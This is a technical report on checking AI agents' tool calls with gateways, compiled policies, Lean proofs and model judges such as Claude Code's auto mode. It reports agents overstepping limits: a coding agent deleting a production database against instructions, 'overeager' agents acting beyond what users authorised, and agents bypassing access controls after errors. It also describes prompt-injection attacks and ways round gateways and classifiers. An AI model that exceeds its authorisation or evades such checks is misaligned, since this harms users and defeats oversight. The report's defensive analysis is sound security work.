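Small inconsistencies can cause trouble for the same reason. The Python and .NET versions of the toolkit use one prefix for agents' identities, while the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use another. A rule that matches only the first prefix will miss agents with the second. If the rule prohibits an action and the default is to allow it, those agents can still take that action. Microsoft plans to use a single prefix from version 4.

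The toolkit also doesn't keep track of an agent's credentials. An agent that receives access to email for one task still has it during the next, even if that task doesn't involve email. An attacker who then takes over the agent can use this access, perhaps by sending requests that bypass the toolkit. Microsoft suggests using credentials that expire quickly, which an operator has to obtain from a separate system.

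The log is less complete than Microsoft's April post implies. The post describes a record of every attempt, decision and "execution outcome", but according to the list of limits, the toolkit doesn't verify whether an action succeeded in the outside world. If a bank rejected a refund after the payment tool had accepted it, the log could still show the action as executed. The refund service would have to compare the log with its bank records to detect the failed refund.

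The toolkit also evaluates each call separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of individually allowed calls.

### Inside the agent's process or outside it

Microsoft's April post places the toolkit between the client and the tool servers, but its checks can run in the same process as the agent. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Developers can add the checks to an existing agent with a few lines of code and have no separate service to maintain.

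The drawback is that other code in the process may be able to change the toolkit's rules in memory or call the payment function directly. An agent that writes Python code and runs it in its own process might be able to do this, while one that can only fill in the arguments of fixed tools has no obvious way to. Siddique calls the policy engine a kernel for AI agents, but it lacks the protection that the processor gives an operating system's kernel from the programs it supervises. Microsoft lists this among the toolkit's limits, describing it as middleware that provides no isolation by the operating system or hardware. In Anderson's terms, a check in the agent's own process may be small enough to analyse but is not tamper-proof.

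AWS puts the check in a separate service. AgentCore Gateway sits between agents and their tools, and AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026, evaluates each request before the gateway passes it on. AWS argues that a model can't be responsible for enforcing limits on itself. It considers checks in agent or tool code more robust than prompts, but hard to audit when scattered across many services. AWS sells the alternative, but a security team would still find one set of policies easier to review than rules in dozens of programs.

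Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway refuses everything the policy doesn't permit. If the policy would always refuse a tool, the gateway also removes that tool from the list the model receives. In the refund service, the mail agent's list would therefore not include the payment tool.

Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, a program can also convert its policies into mathematical formulas and analyse every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. The analysis detects that this condition has no effect, since it covers every order. It can also compare two versions of a policy and show whether the new one permits more. However, it can't detect a policy that is logically sound but different from what the company wanted.

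A separate gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the payment agent had the payment system's password and could connect to that system directly, it could bypass AgentCore. To prevent this, the operator can keep the password where only the gateway can use it, or use egress control to block the direct connection.

A separate gateway can also use a model's judgement. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes Cedar rules that use scores from AWS's content classifiers, for example to block content whose violence score is above a threshold. The rule applies the threshold consistently, but it can't correct a wrong score.

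Checks within the process may be enough for a small application with fixed tools and trusted code, and they are much better than an instruction in the prompt. A separate gateway is safer when agents run their own code or when one team's agents have to follow another team's rules.

### When the gateway is the target

Because every tool call must pass through the gateway, a failure there can affect all of them. If the gateway stops working, the agents must either stop or continue without checks. If attackers take control of it, they can ignore the policy and may obtain any credentials it holds.

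An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 showed how attackers might get into a gateway. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets applications use models from many companies. It mainly passes requests to models, so it isn't a close equivalent of Microsoft's toolkit, but programs like this often run where there are valuable credentials. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code was designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

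Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, and they believe a compromised version ran during a scan. All steps of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing new releases, so a compromised scanner could reach them.

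LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI's time is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, which specified exact versions of the packages it needed.

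LiteLLM replaced its credentials, began separating its build steps and released a clean version. It also started moving to short-lived publishing credentials and signed releases.

The same series of attacks also hit telnyx, another Python package, so the incident doesn't show that gateways are easier to attack than other software. A gateway differs from other software in how much an attacker can reach from it. A malicious update to a toolkit that runs in the agent's own process could read whatever that process can read. With a hosted gateway, the operator depends on the provider to prevent such an attack and has few ways to check that it does.

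Microsoft says it fixes the versions of its build tools and verifies their hashes, which would make an attack through Trivy harder. Operators can also wait before installing new versions. A three-day delay, which PyPI gives as an example, would have avoided the malicious versions of both packages, since PyPI quarantined each within four hours. Waiting may also delay urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions.

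### What six security agencies ask for

Government agencies also recommend checking every request. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance recommends that systems continuously verify an agent's identity and authority, "using a centralised policy decision point for each request".

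One of their hypothetical examples resembles the refund service. A company's support agent gets broad permissions at startup, and the system never checks them again. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another company, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies also recommend giving agents as little access as possible, with credentials that expire when a job is done. A person should approve high-impact actions before they happen, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. The Rego policy does this for refunds, because the payment agent has no influence over the $100 limit.

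Microsoft's toolkit checks each action, as the agencies ask, but some of its defaults fall short of their guidance. The agencies want systems to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, while the toolkit allows everything if no policy is loaded. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, which is hard to ensure when the agent and the logging code run in the same process. An operator can fix much of this by turning on strict mode, getting short-lived credentials from elsewhere and sending the log to another machine.

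The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners see a role for prompts and models. They recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, explicit "do-not-do" rules, filters for prompt injection and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They warn against relying on any single mechanism but give no measurements of how well each one works, so operators can't tell from the guidance how much to rely on each.

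They are stricter about which tasks agents should do, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive ones. Automatic refunds may not qualify, even with a $100 limit. A cautious operator could let the agents prepare each refund and have an employee issue the payment.

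## Turning written policy into code, and what weak rules let through

A gateway enforces only the rules written for it. Most companies already have rules about refunds, bookings and payments, but they wrote them for employees, who can ask a colleague when a rule is unclear. To turn these rules into code, someone has to decide which ones a program can check and then state their conditions correctly. Several research groups now use language models for part of this work.

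### Exact rules and vague ones

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, classifies policies by how exactly they are defined and how firmly they are enforced. A strict policy, such as a list of forbidden words, leaves little to interpret, while a fuzzy one, such as a ban on hateful speech, needs judgement. Hard enforcement is deterministic, whereas soft enforcement depends on a model and comes with no guarantee. Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever the policy is strict enough to allow it, and accepts soft enforcement as the best available for a fuzzy aim such as preventing sycophancy.

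Baracaldo's main complaint is that developers enforce strict policies only by writing them into a prompt, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. She has no objection to using such rules as guidance. Prompt-only enforcement is popular because it takes one sentence and appears to work for any policy. In one incident she describes, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control could have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent had concluded. She also cites experiments by Jha and colleagues in which 64.7% of agent runs that met a simulated error, such as a missing file, led to dangerous actions, such as bypassing access controls. Those experiments involved no attacker.

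Her classification works better for single conditions than for whole sentences. A refund policy might let customers return damaged goods within 30 days. A program can check the date but not the damage, so the gateway has to rely on a person's or a model's record of whether the goods are damaged.

### A new policy for each task: Progent

A fixed policy for an email agent is hard to write because some tasks require sending email, while in others sending email is a way to steal data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

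In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that maintains the policy proposes also allowing tools to read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which may trick the model into proposing to allow that too.

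Before any proposed policy takes effect, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once) compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, Progent applies it automatically. If it expands permissions, it needs approval. For the guarantee to hold, updates that remove one permission and add another must also need approval, or an attacker could trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

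Shi and colleagues report that the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The solver can determine whether permissions have grown but not whether they should have. In the example, the legitimate need for Slack and the attacker's request to forward the inbox both reach the agent through an email, and the approver has to tell them apart. Operators can have a person do this, refuse all expansions, or approve them all automatically. If approval is automatic, an attacker who fools the model can gain any permission the model proposes.

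### Compiling a rulebook: NOMOS

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a company's written policy into rules once, before any agent runs. The compiler splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to tools and conditions, choosing the conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared, such as "the ticket is basic economy". The compiler runs this step five times and keeps the rules that a majority of runs produced. It also tests whether each rule can work, and repairs or rejects those that can't. Each surviving rule keeps the sentence it came from, so an auditor can compare the two.

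No model takes part in the decisions after that. The gate relies only on facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's statement that the user has approved a payment has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one change.

The tests were necessary. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model turned the retail policy's instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidate rules and 13% of the retail ones for such faults. In a separate run with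 all the tests switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

A rule can pass these tests and still be wrong. In a trial with a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

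With the finished rules, the share of changes that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Changes were scored against a separate, hand-written set of rules. The starting rates are lower, at 36.8% and 13.6%, if the policy is read as letting one "yes" from a customer cover several announced changes. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate. It completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, though the gain was statistically significant only on measures that required success in two to four trials of the same task. Retail success barely changed. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had left out of the rules.

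### Policies with proofs: LEANGUARD

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A permit makes a type of action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. LEANGUARD allows a call only under these conditions:

```text
at least one permit holds
and every requirement that applies holds
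and no forbid that applies holds
and every check ran without an error
```

LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error, so it refuses a call if the approval record is lost. Requirements can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has read an order before changing it. LEANGUARD also records each call before the call runs, which prevents the agent from sending a payment again while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

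Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision always matches a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. The proof rules out a large class of bugs in the gateway but, like the analysis of Cedar policies, can't show that the policy is what the company wanted. A language model drafted the rules for τ²-bench, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the written policies that a program can enforce at the tool call.

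The researchers tested five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks each. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, spread across 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LEANGUARD they made none, as the design guarantees, because the same policy both blocks the calls and defines a violation. A model that judged the episodes against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of them without the guard and 6.5% with it. That judge was also one of the tested models, and it sometimes overlooked evidence that the gateway had used.

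Task success depended on the message the agent received after a refusal. It fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD reported only that the call had not run. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation, success was 70.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The effect differed between models, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5.

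On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. These figures overstate what most operators could expect, because the agents were allowed to read data but not change it, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

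LEANGUARD can also look for a permitted version of a refused call. If an agent tries to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in the budget, and the task allows a smaller amount, LEANGUARD can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument value. It found a permitted version for 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method.

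The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and the task succeeded in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. That is encouraging, but the proof shows only that the repaired call follows the policy, and a customer might still have wanted something else.

### How carefully a gateway reads arguments

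A correct policy can still fail if the code that reads a tool call's arguments is carelessly written. Aljumaily and colleagues built four gateways and tested them on 33 variants of harmful calls. The simplest only checked whether a tool was on an allowed list. The next two also checked arguments, one naively and the other with code hardened against tricks. The strictest gave the agent only the permissions the user's request required and limited where confidential data could go.

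Checks on arguments can fail in a few ways. Some examine only one item when an argument holds several, or match only part of a name or address. Others compare text before converting it to a standard form, or don't verify that a value has the expected type. A check on a command may also overlook additional commands on the same line. The general remedy is to parse the argument fully, convert it to a standard form and compare the whole value with what the policy allows.

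The first column of results below needed no language model. The next two columns show the share of 156 attack episodes in which a real model carried out the attacker's goal. The last column gives results from simulated campaigns, in which an attacker had up to 25 attempts and could vary the arguments.

| Gateway | Variants admitted, of 33 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Simulated campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
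| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% | 85% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 85% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% | 8% |

With the real models, the naive and hardened checks did about equally well, because the static attacks did not vary the form of the arguments. In the simulation, where the attacker did vary it, the naive checks failed almost three times as often as the hardened ones. An operator who tested a gateway only with a fixed list of attacks could easily conclude that the naive checks were good enough.

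The low rates in the last row come mainly from the gateway, since both models still proposed the attacker's call in most episodes (64% and 84%). Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are also low partly because the gateway's permissions matched the list of authorised actions used for scoring. The tests covered two small models and 13 tasks that the researchers wrote, and no real attacker adapted to the gateway.

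Task-bound permissions also raised the smaller model's success rate on legitimate work from 50% to 71%. Without a gateway, that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of episodes that involved no attack.

### Rules that are too tight or too loose

NOMOS showed that a strict rule can block legitimate work as well as attacks. Yu and colleagues wrote one-page policies for the four parts of AgentDojo and compiled them. For the Slack tasks, the gate cut successful attacks from 70.5% of cases to none, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The main rule required the user to have named the person, channel or web address that the agent was about to act on. Many Slack tasks involve names that the agent finds by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's. Success on legitimate travel tasks fell by only five points, as fewer of them involve names found this way.

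An earlier version of the Slack rules was accidentally looser. One rule checked for an argument called `recipient`, which the tools it guarded didn't have, so it never blocked anything. With this version, attacks got through in 15 of 105 cases, and 57.1% of legitimate tasks succeeded. Correcting the rule stopped all 15 attacks but reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks to 14.3%.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with the same model. It reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, while NOMOS reduced it to zero. The comparison is by NOMOS's developers, who also wrote the banking policy. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved requests to pay a bill in which the user hadn't given the recipient's account number. A policy based on such a request can't specify the account, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS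 allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. For one of these bills, that rule blocked the legitimate payment as well as the attacker's.

The same rule was too loose in another way. In 8 of 288 attacks, the banking agent followed the injected text and sent money to someone the user had paid before. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and moved $41,250. AgentDojo counts none of these as successful attacks because the attacker's account received nothing, but the account holder had not asked for the payments. Preventing them would require a rule that ties each payment to the user's request for it, which Yu and colleagues have not tested.

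A policy is too loose wherever a rule is missing. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a model that always obeyed the attacker caused average harm of 0.69 on a ten-point scale when the complete task-bound policy was in place. The average rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, and to 3.21 when the chance was 40%.

### Old permissions and conflicting rules

Rules that were correct when written can also become outdated. Baracaldo points to ShieldAgent, a guard that retrieves earlier interactions labelled safe and uses them as examples when it checks a new plan. If an employee has since left the company, those examples may reflect access that the person no longer has. A compiled policy has a similar weakness, because the gate keeps applying the old rules until someone compiles the new document. Baracaldo recommends storing the policy separately from the application,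 so an operator can update it without changing the agent. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the state of the data at the time, so the confirmation becomes invalid if the relevant data changes.

Two correct rules can also conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one policy prohibits an agent from sending email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Languages such as Rego let an operator specify that refusals always take precedence, which makes the result predictable but would block the alert. Hospitals have handled such conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the records of a patient who isn't normally theirs, but someone has to foresee the emergency and write the exception. Baracaldo regards conflicts between exact and fuzzy policies as an unsolved problem.

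### Harm that stays within the rules

With real models, all the attacks that got past the task-bound gateway came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report on a pressure reading and the attacker wanted the report to be false. There were 156 episodes, or 12 per task, and 12 attacks succeeded with the larger model, so it appears to have written the false report every time. The tool, the file and the user's request were all legitimate. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that more argument checking can't reduce this kind of harm.

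Some attacks don't need a tool call. In the customer service and travel parts of DTap, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it. Some direct attacks on medical agents also still worked, including ones that made the agent ignore a patient's allergies. A gateway at the tool call doesn't check the reply, so preventing this harm requires a separate check.

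A person could review the content of permitted actions, though reviewing all of them would take a lot of time. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who saw high-severity actions, and most other actions with side effects once the agent had read untrusted text. With a model that always obeyed the attacker, the reviews reduced the share of episodes with an unauthorised action from 23.1% to 8.7%. The reviewer had to do about 0.6 reviews per legitimate task.

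The simulated reviewer was much less useful without a gateway. Each harmful request had a small chance of being approved, so an attacker could keep asking until one was, and severe actions occurred in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired let them through in 92.6% of episodes. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore added an approval budget, which automatically refuses any requests beyond a fixed number per episode. A budget of one request cut severe actions to 17.3% of episodes, and a budget of two to 37.4%. The smaller budget also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by about four percentage points. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, so these results support having a limit but don't show where an operator should set it.

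## Using a second model to judge tool calls

A gateway can intercept every tool call and have a language model decide whether to allow it. Enforcement is as firm as with fixed rules, because a refused call doesn't run, but the model can misjudge a call. Anthropic uses this design in place of a human approver for its coding agent, and Google uses it to apply company rules written in plain English.

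### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission requests entirely.

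Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a study with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model judging the same commands blocked 89.0% of them. The testers caught only six commands that the model allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

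The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so a developer guarding a production database might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss and is consistent with approval fatigue.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, although some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety. This suggests reserving human approval for a few important actions. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google does something like this in its office software, where agents need a user's confirmation to send email, change who can see a file or make bulk edits. An agent that sends 50 emails a day could still tire its user with confirmation requests.

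### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to decide most of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

A probe first scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as web pages and files. If the text looks like prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request. The probe does not remove the text, so this layer works only if the agent follows the warning.

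A classifier model then checks the actions the agent attempts. Fixed rules let routine actions skip this check, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where the developer can review the changes. Users' own permission rules still apply, unless they are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and launching more agents.

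The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or disabling logs, and operators can edit them. The prompt also explains how to recognise consent. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

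The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This means the agent can't argue for a bad action, and most injected text never reaches the classifier. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier caught fewer unauthorised actions. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

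With this design, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no on each call and is instructed to block at this step when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reviews the same information again and writes out its reasoning. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

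Handoffs between agents need extra checks. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that read only the second agent's session would therefore treat the whole task as authorised, much as the refund service's payment agent trusts the deciding agent. Auto mode checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case injected text took over the agent partway through, but this review only adds a warning.

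### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic's first published results come from three sets of tool calls. One set contains "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. These actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

| Test set and type of error | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
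| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step can only turn a refusal into permission, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 calls, the first step alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both steps together would catch 83 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones. About five in six refusals would still be mistakes. Users can tolerate this only because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

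The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

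The newer figures measure different things, so none directly replaces the 17%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held for attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

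Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for auto mode, however, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than auto mode. The same test gives better evidence for automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its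 Auto-review mode cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a bypass of auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

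### Google's rules in plain language

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, let an operator write a rule as an ordinary sentence. One example from Google Cloud's documentation is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." A rule can cover a single tool or everything an agent does.

When the agent's model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway intercepts the response before the agent receives it. The gateway sends the proposed call, the conversation and the operator's rules to a policy engine. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules, which the model interprets literally. The call must pass both checks, but the operator can turn off the first.

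If the call fails the check, the engine replaces the model's response with a denial message. The agent never receives the call, so it can't run it, but it receives a reason it can give the user. The engine also logs the verdict.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule is that it may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The policy engine allows an email to the company's controller and refuses one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the engine refuses the call because the user never asked for the forecasts to be deleted.

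Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It recommends a trial period in "dry run" mode, which logs verdicts without blocking anything. Its documentation gives no error rates or verdict times, though operators can trace individual requests to measure how long a verdict takes. Each verdict requires a call to a language model, which takes thousands of times longer than evaluating a fixed rule. In the sample log in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, approving one refund used 1,859 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

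The engine also can't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it produces them, so operators have to turn streaming off. They must also list the web paths their agents use to reach models, because the engine doesn't judge requests to any other path.

Google Cloud advises operators to state exact limits instead of using words like "reasonable" and "expensive", because a language model handles hard numbers better. This is sensible advice, but a program could often check a rule with exact limits. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells an agent to refund $10,000, and a deterministic check outside the model enforces the limit. This design is better for a limit in dollars, although a compliance officer can change a plain-language rule without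 a programmer.

Another of Google's examples is more worrying. A rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a named vice president has approved a $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the campaign. The judge has established only that someone claimed to have approval. The $900 refund email also contained only a claim of approval, which the Rego policy for refunds doesn't accept.

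### What a judge can do that a fixed rule can't

The best argument for a model judge is that the same action can be right for one user and wrong for another. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. A fixed rule could ban public sites and administrator roles, but it would also stop developers who need them, because it doesn't account for what the user wanted.

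The meaning of a tool call's content can matter as much as the intent behind it. A program can easily check whether an email is going to a company address, but it is much harder to write one that recognises unreleased results after an agent has paraphrased them. Similarly, a judge with access to the true reading might have noticed that the pressure report that got past the gateway of Aljumaily and colleagues was false.

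Coding agents are also hard to govern with fixed rules because they can write new programs. Whoever writes the rules would have to anticipate what any program might do, while a model can read a script and estimate its effect, as auto mode's classifier does.

Ordinary software can help the judge by supplying facts. Auto mode now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work, then gives the classifier the results. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, the Gemini assistant divides the work differently, with fixed rules handling routine commands and a model judging the ambiguous or risky ones.

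### LivePI's case for checking earlier

Zhao and colleagues, who built the LivePI benchmark, argue that a check at the tool call comes too late to be the only defence. By then the agent's model has read the hostile text, which may have affected its plan and its reply to the user.

LivePI's defence therefore has a filter before the model as well as a gateway before the tools. Both are deterministic, so neither is a model judge. The filter looks for common prompt-injection patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. The gateway checks the filter's warnings, the call's arguments and whether the session has touched sensitive data, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person.

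With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero across 169 cases. In ordinary tasks, the gateway interrupted only nine of 899 calls, blocking one and sending eight to a person. The evaluation favoured the defence, because Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the things the attacks targeted, such as cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence, and the study counted an attack as stopped if a person would have had to review it. Zhao and colleagues report only the combined result, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

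Their argument is most persuasive for harm that needs no tool call, such as a misleading answer. A late check can be enough to stop theft, because the gateway can refuse a payment even if the plan behind it is corrupted. Attackers can also get past an early filter by rewording their text to avoid fixed patterns, and Nasr and colleagues showed that they can defeat trained detectors too.

### When the judge fails along with the agent

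An agent and its judge are both language models, so text that misleads one may mislead the other. Suppose an agent follows 1% of attacks and its judge misses 7% of harmful calls. If the failures are independent, 0.07% of attacks succeed. If the judge misses every attack that fools the agent, the rate is still 1%. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that fool both. Moving the rule to another model also doesn't guarantee better judgement, as the results for most of the untrained guards in PolicyGym show.

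Anthropic reduces the overlap by withholding tool results from the classifier. This doesn't help when the attacker's instructions come through the user, as they did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic points out that a classifier relying on the user's intent then has nothing unusual to detect.

An operator can limit the damage from a wrong verdict by letting the judge refuse calls but never grant permission:

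```text
run the call only if
    the fixed policy allows it
    and the judge does not object
```

An attacker who fools this judge gains only what the policy already permits. The judge's other mistakes block legitimate work, which is a nuisance but usually fixable. This arrangement makes sense whenever a program can check the rule, or when a wrongly permitted action would be irreversible. In the refund service, a judge could hold an $80 refund because the complaint looked copied from others, but it could not release $180 without an approval on record. Google intends its semantic policies to supplement ordinary access controls in this way. Gemini also has a model that can pause high-impact actions for confirmation, even if the user has chosen "Always allow".

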